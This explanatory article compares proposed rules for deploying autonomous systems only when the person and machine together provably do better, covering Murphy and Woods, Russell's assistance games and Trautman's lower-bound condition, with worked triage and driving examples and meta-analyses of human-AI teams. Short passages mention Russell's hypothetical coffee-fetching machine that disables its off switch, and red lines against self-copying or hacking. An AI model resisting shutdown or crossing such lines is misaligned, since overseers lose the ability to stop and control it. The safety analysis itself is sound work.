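# Provable benefit to the human and machine together as a condition for deploying autonomous systems

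## Where the rule comes from and what it asks

Provable benefit to the human and machine together is a proposed condition for deploying autonomous systems. It requires someone to show, before a system is switched on, that the people and the machine together will do better than the people would without it. The idea has no single founder. Versions of it appeared between 2009 and 2017 in robot safety, AI theory and the design of shared controls, and they differ more than their similar wording suggests.

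A driver whose new car can steer, brake and keep its distance on a motorway would like to know, before turning this system on, that she will be better off using it. That could mean fewer crashes, a less tiring drive or a faster one, and these goals can conflict. She also has to choose a comparison, which could be her own unassisted driving, the car driving entirely by itself, or a limit set by a road authority. And she has to decide whether she would be convinced by the maker's road tests, an engineer's calculation or only something as conclusive as a theorem.

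When a driver presses a button to let her car drive itself, the car is an autonomous system, meaning a machine that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. She and the car form a human-machine system, and the results that matter here are those of the pair, not of the car alone. If she turns the wheel against the machine or hits the brake, that is an override, a human instruction that stops, corrects or replaces what the machine is doing. A deployment criterion is a rule about when she may press the button, and the baseline is the arrangement she compares the pair with.

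Proving that someone is "better off" requires a number. The usual one is expected value, which is calculated by giving each outcome a utility (a figure for how much the person values it), multiplying each utility by the outcome's probability, and adding the products. Suppose a driver on an icy mountain road values a safe arrival at 100 and a crash at −900, and crashes on one trip in a hundred. Her expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 900 = 90. If the assisted car halves the risk, the figure rises to 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 900 = 95, and she should press the button. But a second driver with the same crash risk may hate being driven, so a safe arrival in the assisted car is worth only 90 to him. His expected value falls from 90 to about 85, so the car makes him worse off even though it also halves his crash risk.

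In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell traces the method to Antoine Arnauld, who proposed in 1662 that people should maximize expected value, and to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 replaced money with an inner quantity he called utility.

### A standard for whoever deploys the machine

The earliest of the three proposals began as an attack on the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction. Under these laws, a robot must not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Robin Murphy, a specialist in rescue robots then at Texas A&M University, and David Woods, an expert on automation safety at Ohio State University, thought that engineers had started to take these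 laws far too seriously. In CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on a rescue-robotics website, Murphy recalled a researcher who told the press that a robot met the first law because it avoided people, when it actually avoided any source of heat. She drafted alternative laws one Saturday morning, Woods supplied examples of how automation fails, and *IEEE Intelligent Systems* published their article that summer.

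Part of their criticism was practical. A robot cannot keep people from harm unless it can recognize them and work out what they intend, and the robots of 2009 did neither reliably. Those robots also could not follow open-ended speech, which a law of obedience requires. Machines now handle language far better, so the point about speech is weaker today.

Murphy and Woods's objection about responsibility is less dated. Asimov's first law makes the robot responsible for safety, whereas product liability law treats a robot as a product and holds its owner or manufacturer responsible when something goes wrong. Murphy and Woods took the distinction between functional and operational morality from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines*. Functional morality is a machine's own capacity to make moral decisions, and operational morality is the link between what a robot does and the choices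 of the people who design, commission and run it. Asimov's laws assume functional morality and neglect operational morality. That suited Asimov, who, as Woods said in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), used the laws as a literary device and drove his plots with the gaps in them.

So Murphy and Woods address their alternative first law to a person. A human may not deploy a robot unless the "human-robot work system" meets "the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics", which requires more than complying with the law. They also want a formal safety plan, checklists for contingencies, an onboard recorder to show what the robot was doing when something went wrong, and sensible behavior when a radio or satellite signal drops out. (Their other two laws, on how a robot responds to people and hands over control, bear on the design of overrides.) One of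 their cases is a Carnegie Mellon team's 1995 trip from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles in a car that was driving autonomously. The team had neglected to get all the permissions it needed, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas. Under the alternative first law, the deployment was wrong even if the car drove better than its occupants would have.

This is an absolute standard with no baseline. It also depends on someone having written the standard, which is awkward for a new kind of machine. Murphy kept to three laws that mirrored Asimov's to make a point, not to offer a finished code, and she agreed with Woods that anyone who really wanted laws would do better to start over. A later reply, IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016), objected that the alternative laws, like Asimov's, assume a robot able to make moral decisions. That may be a fair objection to the second law, under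 which a robot must respond to people "as appropriate for their roles", but it doesn't apply to the first, where a human makes the decision.

### A gain over having no machine

Russell worried that an AI system that is very good at pursuing an objective will do so at the expense of whatever its designers left out, and that a more capable system will do more damage. A machine with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. An early statement of research priorities, first drafted by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, had already called for AI that is robust "in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed". Russell made this goal more definite in slides for a 2017 talk called *Provably Beneficial AI*. He proposed that researchers define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and then prove the "desired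 theorem" that the human is provably better off with the robot. After that, they should gradually move the framework towards reality.

The phrase "arbitrarily well" is important because Russell wants a guarantee that holds however capable the machine becomes. The benefit therefore has to come from the problem the machine is solving, not from limits on its skill. His candidate is the assistance game, a model in which the machine tries to serve a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are.

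The baseline is the person without the robot, and Russell's later wordings differ in what they claim relative to it. By 2019 his slides, again titled *Provably Beneficial AI*, listed "robot is provably beneficial" as an established theorem for one small model with an off switch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* reports a more guarded result for assistance games, that under certain assumptions about the robot's initial beliefs, the robot has non-negative value to humans. This matches what can be called net benefit, where the expected result for people is at least as good with the machine as without it, though not necessarily better.

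As a long-term goal, Russell (2019) sketches a theorem in *Human Compatible* that uses a different standard. The machine's behavior should, with very high probability, come very close in value to the best behavior possible on any machine with the same computational and physical capabilities. This standard compares the machine with an ideal one rather than with having no machine. But if doing nothing is one of the machine's options, and an idle machine leaves people where they were, then a machine close to the best possible cannot do much worse than having no machine.

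### A floor set by the better member

Russell's comparison leaves out the machine working alone, a baseline that matters when a person and a machine share control of a wheelchair or a vehicle. Pete Trautman, a roboticist, works on this kind of shared control. *A Mathematical Theory of Human Machine Teaming* (Trautman, 2017) opens with what he calls a disquieting paradox, that such teams often do worse than either member would alone. He blames the way designers combine the two decisions. If the person steers left around an obstacle and the machine steers right, a controller that averages the two inputs can drive straight into the obstacle, even though each input was safe.

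Trautman's lower-bound condition requires a team to perform at least as well as the better of its two members would alone. He wants this to hold regardless of how complex the surroundings are, which interface is used, or how unreliable the person or the machine is. If the machine misreads what the person intends, the team should still do as well as the machine would alone, and an unreliable machine should not make the person perform worse. This is demanding because the motorway driver does not know in advance whether she or the car will handle the next ten miles better, yet together they must match whichever does.

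### What each rule forbids

Some invented figures show where the rules part. Let the measure be serious crashes per ten million miles, and suppose that the highest professional standard, in Murphy and Woods's sense, works out at no more than three. (Their standard also covers conduct, such as safety plans and recorders, that no crash rate captures.)

| Driver alone | Car alone | Both together | Murphy and Woods: at most 3 | Russell, 2017 wording: better than driver alone | Trautman: no worse than the better of the two |
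|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 4 | forbidden | allowed | allowed |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

With a driver at six crashes and a car at five, the pair has fewer crashes than either would alone but still exceeds the official ceiling. Murphy and Woods would keep the system off the road, and the driver would go on having six crashes. An absolute standard can therefore block an improvement when the existing situation is bad. It can also be too lenient when the existing situation is good. A very careful driver at one crash could double her rate by turning the system on, and the pair would still be within the ceiling.

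Only Trautman's condition rules out a driver and car that together have two crashes when the car alone would have one. The driver is much safer than she would be unaided, but something in the way she and the car share control causes an extra crash. The remedy is to change how they share control while keeping the machine.

A driver who has two crashes with or without the system gains nothing from it. Only a strict reading of "better off" rules out such a system; Russell's rule would allow it if read as requiring net benefit. On that weaker reading, any system that passes Trautman's test also passes a test of net benefit against the driver alone, because a pair that does at least as well as its better member does at least as well as the driver. A system can pass the net-benefit test and still fail Trautman's.

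None of the three rules covers override, but it matters for the pair with two crashes. If the extra crash happens because the driver grabs the wheel at a bad moment, removing her ability to do so would satisfy the lower-bound condition but leave her unable to stop the car, while letting her keep it would break the condition. Russell's 2019 slides list two separate theorems for the off-switch model, one that the robot has an incentive to let a person switch it off and one that it is beneficial. Whether either property implies the other outside that small model is an open question, and a deployment criterion that covers only benefit does not resolve it.

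### What "provable" means to each author

Someone who promises that the driver will be better off might be relying on a mathematical proof, a verified model or statistical evidence. A mathematical proof derives a conclusion from stated assumptions by steps that nobody can dispute, but it adds nothing to what the assumptions already contained. A verified model is a simplified description of car, driver and road that engineers have checked, by proof or by exhaustive calculation, for some property such as never leaving the lane. The result holds on the road only as far as the description fits. Statistical evidence comes from real miles and crashes. It needs no theory of the driver, but it applies only to conditions like those in which the data were collected.

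In *Human Compatible*, Russell uses a steel beam to explain the gap between proof and reality. An engineer who assumes a perfectly rigid beam is reasoning about an imaginary world, since every beam bends. The analysis is still useful if the calculated forces would bend a real beam only slightly, but it can fail badly if the beam is under heavy compression. Similarly, cryptographers proved certain protocols secure as digital processes, and attackers then recovered passwords from the sound of the keyboard. Russell admits that his own theorems typically assume a rational human, which is probably a much worse approximation than the rigid beam.

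He means "provable" in the mathematical sense, though he calls "provably beneficial" an aspiration rather than a promise. In his 2024 talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he asked the industry for formal guarantees but proposed a narrower target for regulators. He argued that "safe" is too general and too dependent on context to define, so developers should instead have to show that their systems will not cross clearly drawn red lines, such as copying themselves without permission or breaking into other computers. This requirement is easier to state than net benefit but guarantees less, because a machine can cross none of these lines and still leave its users worse off.

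Trautman also wants theorems about a probabilistic model of the person, the machine and their surroundings, so that designers can predict before any trial when a team will fail. He writes that he had already proved that his own method meets the lower-bound condition, under which the team does no worse than either member alone, in various circumstances. The paper he cites for this, *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015), proves that averaging the two inputs is in general not the best way to combine them. However, none of its theorems states the lower bound, and Trautman notes there that he did no experiments. The condition is better read as a requirement he argues for than as a result he has established.

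Murphy and Woods, who do not use the word "provable", have in mind the kind of support that aviation and medical-device engineers assemble: an analysis of how each part might fail and what would follow, tests of the sensors, formal procedures and trained operators. As a litmus test, they suggest that developers imagine a group of experts writing about the robot after an accident, and ask what those experts would say about the safety of the system and the professionalism of the people who built it.

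## Writing the criterion down: better than what, for whom and how surely

Russell's rule and Trautman's are both versions of one inequality. Let V be some measure of results, with higher values better, and let "pair" stand for the person and the machine working together. A deployment criterion then has the general form

V(pair) − V(baseline) ≥ m

where m is a margin that someone fixes in advance. Murphy and Woods's professional standard fits as well, if a fixed number replaces V(baseline). Few people would object to the inequality itself. They disagree about four things it leaves open: the baseline, the measure, the scope (whether the inequality must hold on average, in every kind of situation or for every group of people) and the confidence that someone needs in it before switching the system on.

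The margin can be zero if using the machine requires no money, training or attention. If it requires any of these, a sensible margin is large enough to justify them. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, complain that researchers studying human-AI teams ignore this, and so count a negligible gain that took long deliberation as the same success as a large gain that took little effort.

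An invented example shows how much the four choices matter. A hospital's triage system sends each arriving patient to a treatment area, and a nurse can override it. Reviewers later decide whether each patient went to the right area.

| Cases | Share of all cases | Nurse alone | Machine alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 92% right | 96% right | 95% right |
| Rare | 10% | 80% right | 60% right | 72% right |
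| All | 100% | 90.8% right | 92.4% right | 92.7% right |

The bottom row is an average weighted by how common each kind of case is. For the pair, it is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 72 = 92.7.

### Better than what

If the nurse now works unaided, her current performance is the natural baseline, because patients will keep getting that care if the hospital rejects the system. But this test is lenient when the machine is good, since the pair can do much worse than the machine alone and still pass. The machine alone is the right comparison for a manager who wonders whether the nurse's involvement helps, provided that the machine could do the whole job. Comparing the pair with whichever performs better alone, the nurse or the machine, addresses both concerns.

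Often none of these baselines describes what people would do without the new system. A driver may already have automatic emergency braking, and a nurse may already use a printed checklist. If the checklist brings her to 93%, the triage system at 92.7% is worse than what she already has, even though it beats both the unaided nurse and the machine alone. Using the best existing tool as the baseline avoids this problem, but the test gets harder as tools improve, so a system that passed last year may fail today. Lawmakers can also choose an idealized baseline, such as the careful and competent driver in British law on automated driving.

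With a margin of zero, the baselines give exact definitions of the three conditions that matter most here:

- Net benefit: V(pair) − V(person) ≥ 0.
- The lower-bound condition: V(pair) − max[V(person), V(machine)] ≥ 0.
- Complementarity: V(pair) − max[V(person), V(machine)] > 0.

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) defines complementarity as the pair having a lower average loss than either member alone. Complementarity implies the lower-bound condition, which implies net benefit. The reverse does not hold. For example, a triage pair at 92.4% would tie with the machine, so it would meet the lower-bound condition without complementarity.

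These implications hold only if the measure and the cases stay the same. A car and driver may crash less often together than either would alone, but still fail the criterion when the measure is expected utility, because the driver hates being driven.

All three conditions are also purely relative. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a very unskilled person and a highly inaccurate machine can achieve complementarity just by performing less badly together than either does alone. This is a reason to accompany any comparison with an absolute floor of the kind Murphy and Woods wanted. Separately, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that whether a given pair can achieve complementarity at all depends heavily on how correlated their errors are.

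### What to measure

The triage table counts every mistake equally. That makes the results easy to check, but sending a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room is worse than sending one with a sprained ankle to the resuscitation bay. Expected utility can take such differences into account, along with waiting times and the nurse's fatigue, but someone has to put figures on them.

Those figures can change whether the pair counts as better than the nurse alone. Per 100 patients, the nurse alone makes 7.2 mistakes in ordinary cases and 2.0 in rare ones, while the pair makes 4.5 and 2.8. The pair therefore makes 2.7 fewer mistakes in ordinary cases and 0.8 more in rare ones. If a mistake in a rare case is more than about 3.4 times as bad as one in an ordinary case, patients are better off with the nurse alone.

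A harm rate, such as the rate of deaths or serious crashes, avoids most arguments about utility because it counts only outcomes that everyone agrees are bad. However, it leaves out lesser losses, and serious harms can be so rare that counting enough of them takes years.

Someone who fears a catastrophe may prefer to judge a system by its worst possible outcome. This works when a design can rule that outcome out, as when a limiter keeps a vehicle below a certain speed. It doesn't help with triage, where a patient can die after a mistake by the nurse, the machine or the pair, so all three have the same worst outcome. A compromise is to look at the average effect on the worst-affected tenth or hundredth of people. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) discusses this quantity, among others.

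### On average or in every kind of case

On average, the triage pair shows complementarity, scoring 92.7%, which is 1.9 percentage points above the nurse alone and 0.3 above the machine alone. But it does 8 points worse than the nurse alone in rare cases and 1 point worse than the machine alone in ordinary cases. The pair fails the lower-bound condition in both kinds of case but passes it overall because each member has a weakness that the pair partly makes up for. Giving ordinary cases to the machine and rare ones to the nurse would do better, at 94.4%, if someone could tell the two apart in time.

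A condition that holds in every kind of case also holds on average, as long as the pair and the baseline face the same mix of cases. For net benefit, this is because an average of gains that are all at least zero is at least zero. For the lower-bound condition, a pair that does at least as well as the better member in each kind of case also does at least as well on average as choosing the better member for each kind, which neither member alone can beat. The triage example shows that a condition can hold on average and still fail in some kind of case.

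Judging by the average favors the system that gets the most patients to the right place, and it needs less data than checking every kind of case separately. But which system does best on average depends on the mix of cases. The machine alone would beat the pair if rare cases made up less than one in thirteen of the total, and the nurse alone would if they made up more than three in eleven. A hospital that moves the system from a suburban clinic to a specialist center may therefore lose the benefit even if the software stays the same. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a workshop series chaired by Ufuk Topcu, states more generally that assurance is useful only in its intended context and is "not once and for all".

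Requiring the pair to pass in every kind of case protects against this, but someone has to decide what counts as a kind. Rare cases could be split into children and adults, then by symptom, and eventually into single patients. With one patient per kind, the lower-bound condition compares the pair on each case with whichever member did better on it. Ferrario proves that a pair's gain over this case-by-case benchmark can never exceed its gain over the usual one. In triage the case-by-case benchmark is at least 94.4%, and higher if the nurse and the machine tend to err on different patients. A pair that always adopts one member's answer can at best match this benchmark.

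Net benefit also has a case-by-case version. It requires that the pair never get a case wrong that the nurse would have got right.

### Cases the person would have got right

If the pair gets a case wrong that the person alone would have got right, the error is a counterfactual harm. The idea comes from a philosophical account on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, but in their model half of the patients killed by the second treatment, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without treatment.

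Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over a default action equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. The default, much like a baseline, has to be chosen, and could be a placebo or standard clinical practice. If the default is no treatment, a treatment with a benefit of 30 points and no harm has the same gain as one with a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10, so the gain alone doesn't show that the second treatment does harm.

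In the rare triage cases the difference is 72 − 80 = −8 points, so the harm must be at least 8% of these cases. It cannot exceed 28%, because the pair gets only 28% wrong. Kallus gives the general bounds for right-or-wrong outcomes. The harmed share is at least the person's success rate minus the pair's (or zero, if that is negative), and at most the smaller of the person's success rate and the pair's error rate. Both extremes fit the same accuracy figures:

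| Out of 100 rare cases | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone and pair both right | 72 | 52 |
| Only the nurse alone right | 8 | 28 |
| Only the pair right | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 0 |

In both columns the nurse alone gets 80 cases right and the pair gets 72. The harm depends on how many cases both get right, which can't be determined from their accuracy rates alone. A larger trial would not settle this, even if the hospital assigned patients at random to the nurse alone or to the pair, because each patient would go through triage only once and nobody would see how the other arrangement would have triaged her.

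Splitting the cases by type narrows the range of possible harm. The overall figures of 90.8% and 92.7% are compatible with harm to anywhere from zero to 7.3% of patients. When the rare cases are counted separately, the minimum rises to 0.8%, or 80 patients in every 10,000, while the maximum stays at 7.3%. Further splitting can narrow the range more, but Kallus shows that it gives an exact figure only if, within each type, at least one of the two (the nurse alone or the pair) is always right or always wrong.

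This uncertainty can determine whether the system passes. Suppose a hospital board regards spoiling a correct decision as one and a half times as bad as missing a chance to fix a wrong one. The pair's overall gain of 1.9 points shrinks by half the harm. A harm of 0.8% leaves a gain of 1.5 points, but a harm of 7.3% makes the pair 1.75 points worse than the nurse alone.

The argument for giving harm extra weight, even though the average already includes it, is that people hold a doctor or a machine more responsible for injuries it causes than for those it fails to prevent. The extra weight can also reduce the benefit only slightly. In a model that Richens and colleagues took from trials of the drug aripiprazole, a dose below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the effect. The harm figure comes from the model, though, and no trial could observe it directly.

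*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm differently. Under its definition, it also matters whether the person ends up below some default level of well-being, and an action can harm her even if she would have done just as badly without it. If the machine sends a patient to the wrong area and the nurse would have made the same mistake, the machine has done no harm under the comparative definition but may have done harm under the paper's.

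Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, tried to limit the harm before anyone uses the system. Their program gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers from which she must choose. They assume that shortening a list that still contains the right answer never turns a correct choice into a wrong one. Harm then comes only from lists that omit the right answer when the expert would have chosen it unaided, and researchers can count those cases from her unaided answers. Nobody can verify this assumption, because it compares what the same expert would do in two situations at once. A weaker assumption about average success rates can be tested by experiment, but it gives only upper and lower bounds on the harm, which were often far apart.

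In tests on pictures blurred with noise, every setting that let the program leave any answer off the shortlist caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% cap on harm. The shortlist prevents the expert from giving an answer outside it. This restriction causes the harm, but it also raises average accuracy, so a human and machine together can gain on average because the human cannot override the machine.

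A system can also harm people through one of its effects while leaving nobody worse off overall. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) separates the direct effect of a treatment from its effect through an intermediate step. An assisted car, for example, directly affects steering and also changes how closely the driver watches the road. One driver may get worse steering but become more alert, and another the reverse. If the two effects cancel for each driver, neither is worse off, but each has lost something that a better design might have kept. Even a randomized trial can give only upper and lower bounds on the share of people harmed through each path, as with the share harmed overall.

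### Who counts

If rare cases can happen to anyone, a typical patient would have mostly ordinary visits and an occasional rare one, and her chance of ending up in the right place would rise by 1.9 points on average over the years. But if they always happen to the same people, such as patients with an unusual chronic illness, that group loses 8 points on every visit so that others can gain 3. The table is the same in both situations. Straitouri and colleagues concede that their cap on average harm could leave large disparities between demographic groups. A system could also pass a test of average complementarity despite such disparities.

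Unlike the nurse's patients, pedestrians don't use the system that affects them. They share the road with an assisted car that they didn't buy and can't brake. Suppose, with invented figures, that such cars cut serious injuries among a town's drivers from 60 a year to 40, but raise them among pedestrians from 10 to 15 because drivers pay less attention to crossings. Total injuries fall from 70 to 55. The cars therefore meet a criterion that counts everyone together, and they meet one that counts only users by a wider margin.

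A pedestrian who never drives gets none of the 20 injuries prevented and bears part of the 5 added. Requiring a net benefit for each group separately, compared with the street before the cars arrived, would protect her. The objection is that this gives every group a veto, and here the town would accept 20 more injured drivers to avoid 5 injured pedestrians. The veto is easier to defend if engineers can remove the extra risk, for example by making the cars slow down at crossings, because the town is then choosing between two designs rather than between drivers and pedestrians. If they can't, the town could allow a small negative margin for people who gain nothing, and make up for it with safer crossings or compensation. None of this follows from the mathematics. *Assured Autonomy* predicts that autonomous systems will affect different groups unevenly, which an average over everyone would hide.

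### How surely

A best estimate in the pair's favor may be enough when mistakes do little harm and the system is easy to withdraw. When mistakes are irreversible, people reasonably want stronger evidence, but waiting also harms people if the system really is better. By the usual sample-size formula, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a trial would need about 3,300 patients in each arm to confirm the pair's 1.9-point advantage over the nurse, and about 120,000 in each to confirm its 0.3-point advantage over the machine. A single hospital may therefore be able to confirm net benefit but not complementarity.

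Another approach is to build the guarantee into the machine. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a person proposes a list of possible answers and the machine edits it. The user limits how often the machine may drop the right answer when the person listed it, and how often it may fail to add the right answer when she didn't. (The paper calls the second requirement "complementarity", a different sense from the one used here.) If she lists the right answer 80% of the time, limits of 5% and 50% ensure that the final list contains it at least 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% of the time. If the first limit is 30%, the guarantee drops to 66%, and she might have done better alone. So the limits ensure a net benefit only if the user chooses them with the person's own skill in mind. If the machine's thresholds for dropping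 and adding answers are set once, in advance, the guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the ones used to set them. An online version avoids this assumption by adjusting the thresholds after every case, once the right answer is known.

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, extended the online version to conversations of several rounds and let users write their own rules for when the machine's list must contain the right answer. They guarantee the long-run rate of errors in the machine's list, but the person makes the final decision. To test how the list affects that decision, they had 50 participants glimpse a picture and guess how many shapes it contained. Participants could revise their guess after seeing the machine's list. In one version of the system, those who had started with the right answer abandoned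 it 5.1% of the time when the list included it and 35.3% of the time when it didn't. They usually kept the right answer even when the list omitted it, so the list influenced their decisions but didn't determine them.

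## Finding out whether the pair can beat both of its members

A claim of complementarity requires three scores on the same task: the person's alone, the machine's alone and the pair's. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported all three, and found 106, on tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying satellite images. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two members.

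### The record so far

Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to an effect size, Hedges' g. This is the pair's average score minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within the groups), with a small correction because small samples exaggerate the difference. Against the better member, the average g was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a loss of 2.3 percentage points if the standard deviation is 10 points. Against the person alone, g was +0.64, a gain of 6.4 points with the same standard deviation. The average pair therefore offered a net benefit but failed the lower-bound condition.

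The +0.64 average may be too high, because statistical tests suggest that studies with a gain over the person alone were more likely to be published. The −0.23 average may slightly overstate the pair's loss, because the baseline is whichever member scored higher in each experiment, and when the two are close the higher score is partly luck. The results also varied far more than chance would explain, so neither average is a good guide to any particular system.

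The results vary partly by task. Pairs did worse than their better member in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), but did better in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (+0.19). The gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the machine filling in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

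It mattered even more which member was stronger. Where the person was better alone, the pair beat both members (+0.46). Where the machine was better alone, the pair fell well short of it (−0.54). Two experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and a machine with the same accuracy, show the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
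| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. This fits the two experiments but remains a hypothesis.

Most of these systems did not use generative AI, which seemed promising for complementarity because it suits creative tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later synthesized results on generative AI alone from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study. The pair again did better than the person alone (+0.53) but worse than the better member (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the machine alone, which is needed to tell whether the pair beat both members.

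AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for this synthesis. Researchers checked 30 papers at each stage in what they called a sanity check, so errors may remain. In the synthesis, pairs did better against both baselines when the person and the machine handled different parts of the task. That comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

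People may also need time to learn when a machine is reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that most gave participants little opportunity to learn, for example through feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Machine explanations were associated with complementarity when participants also got such feedback, and with losses when they didn't. The evidence is tentative because few experiments varied feedback directly. Still, a trial without feedback may understate what a pair could achieve after months of working together.

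### A ceiling for choosing between two answers

If the final answer is always either the person's or the machine's, the pair's success rate can be at most 1 minus the probability that both are wrong. This is the case-by-case benchmark from the triage example.

That probability depends on the error correlation, or how far the person and the machine make their mistakes on the same cases. To calculate it, score each case as 1 if a member gets it wrong and 0 if not, and take the ordinary correlation between the person's scores and the machine's. Call this ρ, and let e<sub>H</sub> and e<sub>M</sub> be the error rates of the human and the machine. Rearranging the definition of correlation gives

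P(both wrong) = e<sub>H</sub>e<sub>M</sub> + ρ√[e<sub>H</sub>(1 − e<sub>H</sub>)e<sub>M</sub>(1 − e<sub>M</sub>)]

If each member is wrong 20% of the time, the probability that both are wrong on the same case is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is how often both would be wrong if their errors were unrelated, and the second adjusts for shared weaknesses.

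| Error correlation | Both wrong | Exactly one right | Ceiling | Result if the pair picks correctly in three out of four disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% | 84% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 3.2% | 81.6% | 80.8% |

The pair can gain only in cases where exactly one member is right. If each member alone is right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, there are about 3 such cases in 100. Always picking the right member in those cases would raise the pair's score by only 1.6 points, and picking by coin toss would leave it at 80%. If the correlation is −0.25, the two never err together, and the pair could score up to 100%.

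When one member is stronger, the pair has to do better than always siding with that member, which is a higher standard than a coin toss. If errors in the hotel-review task were uncorrelated and participants always ended up with either their own unaided answer or the machine's, the two answers would have differed in about 48 reviews out of 100. The machine would have been right in 33 of these. Since the pair scored 69%, participants would have picked the right answer in 29, which is better than guessing but worse than always accepting the machine's answer. In the bird task, the same assumptions give 36 disagreements, in which the person's unaided answer was right 22 times and participants picked the right answer 31 times. The real correlations may have been different, so these counts are only illustrative.

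Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, offer a way to analyze such results without assuming anything about how people think. They sort cases by whether the person's initial answer, the machine's answer and the final decision were each right. Suppose that the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree. Then two comparisons settle whether the pair shows complementarity:

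- It beats the machine alone if the person rejects the machine's wrong answers more often than she rejects its right ones in favor of her own mistakes.
- It beats the person alone if the machine's advice corrects her mistakes more often than it talks her out of right answers.

Rejecting the machine's answer is a simple form of override, so the first comparison is between good and bad overrides. If participants had been unable to override the machine, accuracy would have risen from 69% to 73% in the hotel-review task and fallen from 90% to 73% in the bird task. Whether being able to override the machine helps people depends on how well they use that ability, at least when accuracy is the only measure.

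In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found that people may stop correcting a machine that is much stronger than they are, and the pair then loses its chance to beat both of its members. They call this a dominance trap. They also found that a pair could still beat both members despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong advice, if the person and the machine made their mistakes on different cases.

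The ceiling does not apply when the person and the machine can produce an answer that neither had at first, as they might by talking a problem through or writing something together.

### A published threshold that does not hold up

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have proved that a rule combining two answers and two levels of confidence can beat both members if, and only if, their error correlation is below a certain threshold. If they are right, a single figure for error correlation could show that complementarity is impossible.

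The paper gives three versions of the correlation threshold, which conflict at high accuracy. If both members have the same accuracy a, the printed formula reduces to a²/(1 − a), but the paper then approximates the threshold as a. In its plain-English explanation, a correlation of 0.8 is acceptable for members who are right 80% of the time, but nearly perfect members need a correlation near zero.

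| Accuracy of each member | Printed formula | Stated approximation | Plain-English explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | not given |
| 80% | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.99 | near 0 |

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the printed formula rules nothing out above an accuracy of about 62%. According to a footnote, the formula is exact only for members who do little better than chance, and an extended version covers other cases. That explains the 3.2, but not the use of the approximation at 80% or the claim about nearly perfect members.

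The impossibility claim has a deeper problem. In the paper's model, each member receives a noisy signal that tends to be higher when the right answer is yes, and the signal's strength can be read from the member's confidence. If the members are equally accurate, a rule can add the two signals. This doubles the gap between the average signals for yes and no, but it less than doubles the noise unless the noise is identical in both. So if the noise is jointly normal, the sum is more accurate than either signal at any correlation below 1, and equally accurate members have no threshold lower than 1.

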